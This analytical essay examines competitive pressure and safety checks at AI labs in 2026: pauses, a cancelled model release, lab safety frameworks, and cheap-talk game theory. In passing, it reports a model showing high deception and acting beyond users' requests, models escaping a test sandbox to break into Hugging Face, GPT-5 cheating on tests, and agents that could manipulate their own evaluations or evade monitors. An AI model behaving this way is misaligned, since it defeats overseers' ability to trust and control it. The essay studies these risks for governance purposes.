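OpenAI came out of the pause either slightly ahead of Anthropic or clearly behind it, depending on the outside test. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 points on its general index, the same as OpenAI's previous best model and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model came first on another index, from the research group Epoch AI, with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. Neither index can show where OpenAI would have been without the pause.

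The pause had no visible effect on sales. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second quarter and the third, when the pause took place. Anthropic was already ahead by then. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue run rate (recent revenue extended to a full year) at just over $40 billion in late August, while Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. The pause began on July 20, too late to explain a gap that large.

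However, customers buy models that already exist, so two weeks without training would probably not affect revenue until months later. OpenAI was also waiting mainly for security improvements, not for someone to check a safety claim. The episode is fairly good evidence that a large lab can survive a short pause in training. It is much weaker evidence about an eight-week wait, or about a smaller lab with no other models to work on.

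### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back. The model also had commercial promise. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes expectations of a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

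In the deployment model of Choi and colleagues, this is a test that catches an unsafe AI. OpenAI was delayed by acting on a test result rather than by waiting for one, but the effect on competition is similar, because its rivals had the market for the newest models to themselves for a while. OpenAI's next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the delay was between about two and seven weeks, depending on when in October the company would have released GPT-6.1 Astra. That is shorter than the eight-week check that labs A and B face.

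OpenAI's ranking barely moved in that time. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 57, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The next day, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was available only to selected users, took first place with a score of 60, and OpenAI dropped to third among the labs. GPT-6.2 Astra then passed Carbon by scoring five points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

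OpenAI thus spent about three weeks one place lower than before. It may have lost more than that, because GPT-6.1 Astra would have led the index at the end of October if it had scored as well as its successor. But the model never came out, so any score for it is a guess.

The revenue figures are more worrying for OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations. The Journal's anonymous sources blamed this at least partly on GPT-6.2's poor reception.

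There are good reasons to believe them. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' coding index, and coding is a large market. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked it first on its broad test of professional work but found it bad at software engineering. OpenAI also charged 20% less for it than for GPT-6 Astra, so revenue would have fallen unless customers used more of it.

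However, GPT-6.2 was on sale for only about the last two weeks of those two months. Unless revenue rose in October and then fell, something else must have been holding revenue back earlier. The missing October release could have done so, as could competition, since Anthropic was winning business customers throughout the year. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) described OpenAI's troubles in August, before OpenAI had cancelled anything.

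The public figures aren't detailed enough to separate these causes, but they can be used to estimate how large the loss could be. If $50 billion is 20% below what OpenAI expected, it expected about $62.5 billion, so the shortfall is $12.5 billion a year, or about $1 billion a month. Even if the cancelled model accounted for the whole shortfall, the loss would not force OpenAI out of the race. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, and it reportedly expects to burn $45 billion this year. The lasting loss could be larger if customers who moved to a rival in October don't return. It could also be smaller than this estimate, because run rate is an informal measure and OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates the figure.

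We also don't know what a release would have cost OpenAI. Customers might have abandoned a model that deceived them or did things they hadn't asked for, and the damage might have spread to OpenAI's other products. The events of autumn 2026 are the best available evidence that holding back a release can cost a lab money, but they are weak evidence.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot gave up some capability instead of time. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model less useful to criminals. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

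Kimi K3.1 Pro still did well against its competitors. It scored 46 points on Artificial Analysis' October index, 12 behind the leader but the highest of any open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Moonshot had announced the weights but did not publish them until November 4. The best models whose weights were already available scored 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro even beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. The missing material might have been expected to hurt it there, since hackers need many of the same skills. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it still led the open-weight models on December 3.

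Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead," and Moonshot had a lead. It also kept most of the model's hacking ability, so its experience is little evidence of how much a stricter measure would set a lab back.

### An experiment with a slow, safe option

With so few real cases, experiments are useful, even though they can't establish whether real labs lose ground by waiting. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the safe option was slower by design, so the results show only how people behave when they know that waiting will set them back.

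The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Most of the analysis uses 2,888 choices by 338 players. Each player ran a company and competed with one other player. In every round, the two chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Players also earned points each round.

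| Points for a player who chooses | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player whose company was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the prize if they were level. Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

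These rules make a small amount of risk very attractive. By this reference's own calculation, two players who always choose safe over nine rounds (the average length of the game) earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe once, that player wins the race. Even in the 90% group, one unsafe round in nine means only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points, while the careful rival gets about 9.

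Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so their remaining results are hypotheses for a future experiment to test.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In the simpler version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice more than doubled if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players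 who had just chosen unsafe while their rival chose safe, being ahead did not seem to encourage caution. In a second statistical model, in the paper's supplement, neither the effect of copying nor that of falling behind quite reaches significance.

The experiment therefore gives weak support to the idea that a lab cuts corners because it is behind, and somewhat better support to the idea that labs imitate each other. In the stag hunt between labs A and B, imitation can help as well as harm, since a lab that waits may encourage its rival to wait too. But the players had little at stake, and their choices could not hurt anyone outside the game.

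### What second place is worth in science

Scientists have raced one another for much longer than AI labs have, and the effects are unusually easy to measure in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of each structure's quality. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used this archive to study how competition affects quality and how much scientists lose by coming second.

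*Race to the Bottom* (2025) used what scientists could have known in advance to estimate how important each structure was likely to be. The more promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but with lower-quality results.

Important proteins might be harder to study, which could explain why their structures were lower quality. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at researchers whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Among these researchers, the link between a structure's promise and its quality was weaker, when it should have been about as strong if difficulty were the whole explanation. This is better evidence that racing lowers quality than anything we have from AI labs, because it covers thousands of projects and includes a group under less pressure to race.

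In *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost such a race were 2.5% less likely than the winners to publish their work and 18% less likely to get it into a top-ten journal, and that they received 20% fewer citations. Losing was a real setback, but teams that came second still benefited a good deal from their work.

If the winner receives 100 citations and the loser 80, the winner has about 56% of the total. This is roughly comparable to a first-mover share of 55% in the deployment model, where labs A and B were in a stag hunt and could both have waited. Structural biologists still rushed their most promising work. One reason may be that they overestimated the penalty for being scooped, as the researchers whom Hill and Stein surveyed did. AI labs may also overestimate what they would lose by waiting, and so rush even when they would lose little.

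The comparison between scientific teams and AI labs has limits. A scientist can cite both teams, while a business may choose only one AI supplier. A lab that gets ahead can also use its model to speed up its own research. And if a rushed protein structure is poor, someone can publish a better one, but the damage from an unsafe AI may be irreversible.

### When customers pay for safety

The race models treat safety mainly as something that slows a lab down. But safety can also be part of what customers are buying, in which case a lab that skips it may lose ground. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, which might be travel agencies using it as a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the loss.

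The lab first decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms decide whether to add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. Even if accidents cost the lab nothing directly, it has a reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble.

Competition between the firms increases their demand for safety. The following example applies Tsoy's formulas to numbers chosen for this reference. Two firms sell similar products, and each earns a profit of 100. Their costs, including accidents, are 40% of the highest price any customer would pay. If one firm makes its chatbot safer and cuts its costs to 30% of that price, its profit rises to 163, before subtracting the cost of the improvement. Its rival's profit falls to 79 because some customers switch. The first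 firm would therefore pay up to 63 for an improvement that raises the two firms' combined profit by only 42.

The lab's own incentive is weaker. It has to bargain over the price, so it receives only part of the value its safety work creates, and Tsoy finds that it may invest too little as a result. The main version of the model has only one lab, so it can't show what happens when labs race. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

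Customers can therefore reward a lab for fixing problems they notice. Some of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were probably of this kind. People who use an AI agent at work would soon notice it going beyond its instructions, so cancelling the release may have been commercially sensible as well as cautious. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against deception they never discover, or against harm that falls mostly on other people.

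In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) goes further and argues that competition has made models safer. Rinehart thinks the pressure to release new models gave labs a strong reason to build better alignment tools. Rinehart's main example is Petri, the AI auditor that Chen and colleagues used to test their methods. It gave researchers a score they could try to improve, and over 2025 the measured misalignment of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fell while their capabilities rose.

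Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people can't know in advance what will make them safe and have to find out by trial and error. On this view, a lab that stops because the next step might be dangerous also gives up the chance to learn how to manage that danger. Like Gans's case for small trials, this argument works best where a lab can see its mistakes and undo them.

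The trend in the scores is evidence that a competitive industry can improve alignment, but it doesn't show that competition caused the improvement. xAI faced much the same competition as the other labs, yet Rinehart admits that it was "a different story altogether". The scores may also exaggerate the progress, since labs can train against an auditor and models can recognise its tests. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue with more capable models. Five months after the article appeared, OpenAI's tests found too much deception in GPT-6.1 Astra.

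## What do labs' own rules say when checking runs late?

OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests had caught the deception before the planned release. If a check is unfinished when a release is due, the leading labs' written rules mostly let the company decide whether to go ahead. These rules are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and those of its two main American competitors, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In each, the company describes the dangerous abilities it looks for and the protection a model needs once it has them.

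| | Who decides whether the evidence is enough | When the lab must get an outside check | What a careless rival can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | When OpenAI itself thinks a deployment warrants one and good testers are available | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on four conditions |
| **Anthropic** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | When its oversight trust asks, or when a very capable model's public report leaves out important evidence | Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone |
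| **Google DeepMind** | The company's own governance bodies | "Where required or appropriate" | The February 2025 version made Google's adoption of the rules depend partly on other labs |

### Who decides that the evidence is enough

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the plans that depend on it. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

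The Trust can demand an outside review. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange one only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk themselves. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or that automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. A lab could therefore act on findings from much less capable automated researchers long before it had to show them to an outsider. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report and urged it to request one next time.

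Google DeepMind's rules also give it a lot of discretion over when to involve outsiders. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April 2026 update an improvement overall, but criticizes the new governance section as thin and says the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework after the Hugging Face break-in, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18. Two weeks later, OpenAI used the framework it was replacing to declare Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it launched the model two days after that. Outsiders can't be sure who assessed Astra, because the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI says the team remains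 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI, however, restricted Astra before it was certain of the model's capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had only a few days of internal results, plus expert assessments, when it concluded that it could not rule out critical capabilities. It spent the next 25 days gathering more evidence. Acting on an unchecked finding can be the cautious choice when the finding is bad news, because a false alarm would have delayed OpenAI somewhat, while a false all-clear could have left a dangerous model in an insecure environment.

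### Reviews that arrive after the decision

Anthropic's rules allow an outside review to finish after the decision it covers. The company sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The comments can therefore arrive more than five weeks after the board sees the report. Anthropic wants reviews to eventually come before decisions, and may later require this.

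So far, reviews have taken longer. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The evaluator METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) published the review on May 8, about three months after Anthropic had released the model. The risk may still have been very low, but if it was higher, customers had already been using the model for those three months.

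The next review was more favourable but no quicker. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That doubt became public 16 weeks after July 15, twice the length of the check that labs A and B face, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

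Some models can go even longer without a report. Anthropic may stop collecting information for a Risk Report 30 days before publishing it. If the company starts using a new model internally just after that cutoff, and the next report comes out six months after the last, about seven months will pass before a Risk Report covers the model. If Anthropic judges the model significantly riskier than its predecessors, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of that judgement, but it can keep using the model in the meantime.

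More frequent reports would not necessarily be better. In 2024, Anthropic went from requiring a full assessment every three months to every six, because its teams were spending their time running tests often rather than improving them. OpenAI's 2025 revision instead put more weight on automated testing, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes. Automation makes it easier to test every release on time, but only for risks that an automatic test can detect.

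A lab can also delay a release until the check is finished. In its November 2026 statement on managing frontier risk, OpenAI reported that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The cancelled October release makes this believable, although OpenAI still decides for itself when a model has met the requirements.

### If a rival releases without safeguards

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune quoted critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential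 risks.

The clause makes the most sense for misuse. A criminal who can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model gains little from access to another, so OpenAI's safeguards would inconvenience its customers without preventing much crime.

It makes less sense if the danger comes from the model itself, as with hidden deception. Suppose, for illustration, that one careless lab's model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and four careful labs' models each have a 1% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 13.5%. If one careful lab relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 5%, the total rises to 17%. That lab's risk is still half the careless lab's, and it might not consider the increase meaningful. If all four careful labs do the same, the total doubles to 27%, though each could believe it has kept to OpenAI's conditions.

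Anthropic's policy also allows it to argue for going ahead because a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create. The policy calls this "marginal risk analysis". If such an argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. When Anthropic relies partly on this argument and judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to press for regulation.

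### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic used to promise more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. But a footnote in the 2025 version allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

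On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with two sets of measures. It expects to carry out the first set regardless of what other companies do. The second set contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends that developers whose models can automate AI research protect those models from even the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive.

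Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make that argument about their own models, it will delay until its safeguards match theirs. Neither promise covers labs A and B, which are level and can't see what the other is doing. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

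Anthropic's reasoning resembles the prisoner's dilemma. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protection, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The race models only partly support this argument. In Gan's model, a lab's promise to pause even if others don't has some value, but much less than a rule holding every lab to the same pace. Anthropic could answer that it is more careful than the labs that would overtake it, so the race would be more dangerous without it. But every lab can believe this about itself, and no lab will pause if they all act on that belief.

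Many critics are still not convinced that Anthropic is being careful enough. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about the company's risk-taking that appeared the day before its stock market launch in November. Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement.

Anthropic then did pause, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that AI companies should slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. He also warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, the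 delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

So a lab can drop a promise to pause and still pause nine months later. The pause is only days old, so it is too early to tell how much it will hurt Anthropic. It also came when Anthropic's best model led a widely used ranking, which is when a delay does a lab the least harm. The old promise was meant to apply even when Anthropic was behind, unless a rival triggered the exception.

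### Use inside the company

A lab can avoid many of these rules for a while by not releasing the model. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the safeguards for "High" capability only for external deployment, and it requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches "Critical" capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises its practices for European regulators, commits the company to assessing risk before external deployment, but only "in some cases" before internal use.

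This matters more as labs hand their research to AI agents. An agent inside a lab may have access to code, computing power and the training of later models, which few customers have. Anthropic warns in its policy that such an agent could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about whether they are safe.

Labs sometimes remove safeguards on purpose. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full hacking ability. This was reasonable, because a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about how well it could attack. But safety then depended on the controls meant to isolate the models. OpenAI acted on the claim that its test environment was safe, which proved false when the models got around those controls.

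OpenAI has since tightened these controls. It now trains models in environments without internet access, and monitoring stops the work automatically if a model gets online, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. A fast shutdown makes it safer to act in part on an unchecked finding, but only if somebody notices the problem, so it would do little against a model that deceived its monitors.

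Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company reviews models before deploying them internally. Company policy also requires Risk Reports to cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But Anthropic can deploy such a model first and explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable.

### Evidence that AI helped to produce

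The clearest example of a model helping with its own safety assessment is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document Anthropic published with the model in February 2026 to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic's staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged in the card that a misaligned model could use this access to influence measurements of its own capabilities. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, given what else it knew about the model's behaviour.

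OpenAI described something similar in the same month. According to *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), the team behind that coding model used early versions of it to debug its training and diagnose its test results. The announcement doesn't connect this work to any particular safety finding.

In both cases, AI helped to produce the evidence, but it isn't clear that its contribution was decisive. People provided the deciding evidence on one important question about Opus 4.6, which was whether it was capable of dangerous autonomy. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that they could no longer rule this out, so the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Their opinions were informed, but they worked for the company that wanted to release the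 model.

Evidence from AI can also be better checked than evidence from people. Anthropic built an automated system to search for jailbreaks of its classifiers, the filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. It then compared the system's findings with those of outsiders who had searched for the same weaknesses in exchange for rewards between April and September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the company's conclusion that it had met its goal of matching or beating the outsiders' combined efforts. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but the outsiders' results provided an independent benchmark.

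Outside evaluators use AI this way too. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming on its tests. The review also caught the model cheating many times, which shows that it could detect at least some bad behaviour. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the tests made METR more confident, although OpenAI was the company being evaluated.

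An error can go unnoticed for a long time even without AI contributing to it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, during which it relied on a safeguard that was weaker than it believed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the disclosure led the company to retroactively give a worse rating to the risk of people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons.

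Very few documented cases, if any, show a lab basing a decision on an AI-generated safety finding that nobody had validated. Opus 4.6 comes closest, but its system card doesn't identify a result that the model got wrong or a decision that would have been different without its help. Labs may rarely act on such findings, or they may not report doing so because a system card would have to trace each result to whoever produced it and explain how much it influenced the decision. Outsiders usually can't reconstruct this afterwards.

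The absence of cases will become less reassuring as AI does more of the safety work. Anthropic's August Risk Report already includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models. Claude may catch mistakes the human authors missed, but it could share the blind spots of the models under review.

Anthropic's policy recommends "very high evidentiary standards" when AI systems may be responsible for much of the research behind a risk assessment, including a careful analysis of whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. This recommendation applies only once models can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It is also one of the industry-wide measures that Anthropic has not promised to follow alone.

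## Do safety claims tell rivals anything if nobody can check them?

A safety claim that nobody can check still carries some information if the lab and its listeners want similar things, but none if the lab would make the claim whether or not it was true. The theory of cheap talk (messages that take no effort to send and that the receiver can't check) lets us calculate how much a listener learns in cases between these two. But the theory assumes that the lab knows whether its claim is true, and a lab that hasn't validated its claim often doesn't.

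### How much a lab can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects both. In the model, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a lab knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while listeners know only that every level is equally likely. Listeners want to act on the true level. The lab wants them to act as if the level were higher by *b*, because it wants more sales or fewer restrictions than the true level justifies. It doesn't want them to overestimate the level by more than *b*, since a listener who trusted the model far too much might cause an accident that also hurt the lab.

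If *b* is 0.1, exact claims can't work. If listeners believed them, a lab at 0.5 would claim 0.6. Once listeners learned to subtract 0.1, the lab would claim 0.7, and so on. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that vague claims can still work, because the only exaggeration available may be bigger than the speaker wants.

Suppose the lab says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at *x*. Listeners who hear "low" assume x/2, the middle of that range, and listeners who hear "high" assume (1 + x)/2. A lab exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two words, so the level it wants listeners to assume, x + b, has to lie halfway between these estimates. This gives

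x = 1/2 − 2b,

which is 0.3 when *b* is 0.1. Listeners then assume either 0.15 or 0.65. A lab at 0.25 would like them to assume 0.35, but it still says "low", because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is.

Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), part of an MIT course, gives the general rule that each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. If *b* is 0.1, the second and third ranges would have to be more than 0.4 and 0.8 wide, which is too much for a scale of length 1, so the lab can use only two messages. Once *b* reaches 0.25, even two ranges don't fit, and the lab can convey nothing. If *b* is only 0.02, the lab can use five messages, with boundaries at 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64.

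Bad news is therefore more precise than good news. In the example with two messages, "low" means between 0 and 0.3, while "high" means between 0.3 and 1. Even so, the two messages remove 63% of the listeners' average squared error. If the lab could commit to telling the exact truth, it would also gain. Its own average squared error would fall from 0.041 to 0.01, because its listeners would no longer have to guess.

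In another equilibrium, listeners ignore everything the lab says, so the lab has no reason to say anything meaningful. This equilibrium always exists, but Farrell and Rabin find it implausible when both sides would gain from talking. People normally start from a statement's literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### Who is listening

Whether a safety claim that nobody can check is informative depends on who hears it. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and only the worker knows how able she is. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, the employer can find out by asking her. If the demanding job pays better and she would want it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing by asking.

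A customer who thinks a model is safe will buy it. The lab wants the sale whether or not the model is safe, so its assurance is weak evidence of safety, unless the model's faults would soon show and drive the customer away. A regulator who believes the assurance might allow a release or inspect the lab less often. The lab and the regulator both want to avoid a disaster, but the lab keeps the profits and bears only part of the damage, so it wants more freedom than a fully informed regulator would give it.

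A rival's response is harder to predict. If Lab A announces that its deception fix works and explains the method, Lab B may adopt it. If A keeps the method secret, B learns mainly that A is about to move faster, and may skip some of its own checks to keep up. In the earlier extension of the 2013 race model, B cut its checking from 75% to 70% when only A believed in a fix.

B can't easily trust bad news from A either. If A tells B that the fix fails, A may be trying to prevent a disaster that would hurt them both, or to make B give up a method that works. The warning is more believable if enmity is low. A may also prefer to say nothing. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that in a race to invest, the firm less likely to disclose its failures has an advantage.

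A lab that wants the sale whatever the truth is can still make believable comparisons between its own products. Wolitzky gives an example, due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two products who doesn't care which one the customer buys. If the seller says nothing, the customer buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which product is better, the probability rises to 2/3, and the seller has no reason to lie. A lab could similarly tell customers which of its two models is safer. But if it earned a little more from one of them, it would have a reason to recommend that one, and Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria hold up when the seller has even a small preference of this kind.

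A regulator might also question two labs that have both tested the same fix. In one arrangement Wolitzky describes, the receiver responds to any disagreement with an action that both senders dislike. Here, the regulator might forbid both labs to use the fix if their answers differ. Neither lab then gains by lying if it expects the other to tell the truth. However, the labs could agree on a lie beforehand, or both believe the same false result.

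### "We will check if you do"

A lab that says "we will check if you do" is making a promise about a choice it has yet to make, unlike a lab that says "our system is safe," which is a claim of fact. Farrell and Rabin use two tests for such promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

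A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests, because each player wants the other to cooperate but has no incentive to cooperate itself. Labs A and B are in this position when the first to deploy keeps 80% of the market, so neither would have reason to believe the other's promise to wait for the check.

Promises have a better chance of being believed in a coordination game. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by doing the same. But the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that the promise isn't self-signaling. A hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, since he then gets 8 instead of 7.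 Honest and dishonest hunters would therefore make the same promise, and the listener needs to be at least 87.5% sure that it will be kept before joining the stag hunt.

Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that this objection has merit but suspect that talking would help the hunters anyway. They note that experiments generally support this, and that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices even when nothing they say is binding.

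Aumann's objection applies to labs only if a lab that plans to deploy gains when its rival waits. In the earlier example where the first mover keeps 55% of the market, such a lab earns less when its rival waits (0.227) than when its rival also deploys (0.345), because a lab that deploys alone carries the whole liability. A lab that waits earns more if its rival waits too. Each lab therefore wants its rival to believe its promise to wait only if it intends to keep that promise.

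By this reference's own calculation, the promise passes both tests until the first mover's share reaches about 69%, which covers nearly all of the range where the game is a stag hunt. The labs also need much less trust than the hunters. When the first mover's share is 55%, a lab does better by waiting if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait too is more than about 8%.

This result depends on labs paying for the harm they cause. If liability fell from 12 times a period's profit to 10, each lab would do better by deploying regardless of what the other did, and the promise would mean nothing. A lab may also misjudge which game it is in. If it thinks the first mover keeps 80% when the true share is 55%, it won't make the promise or believe the other lab's.

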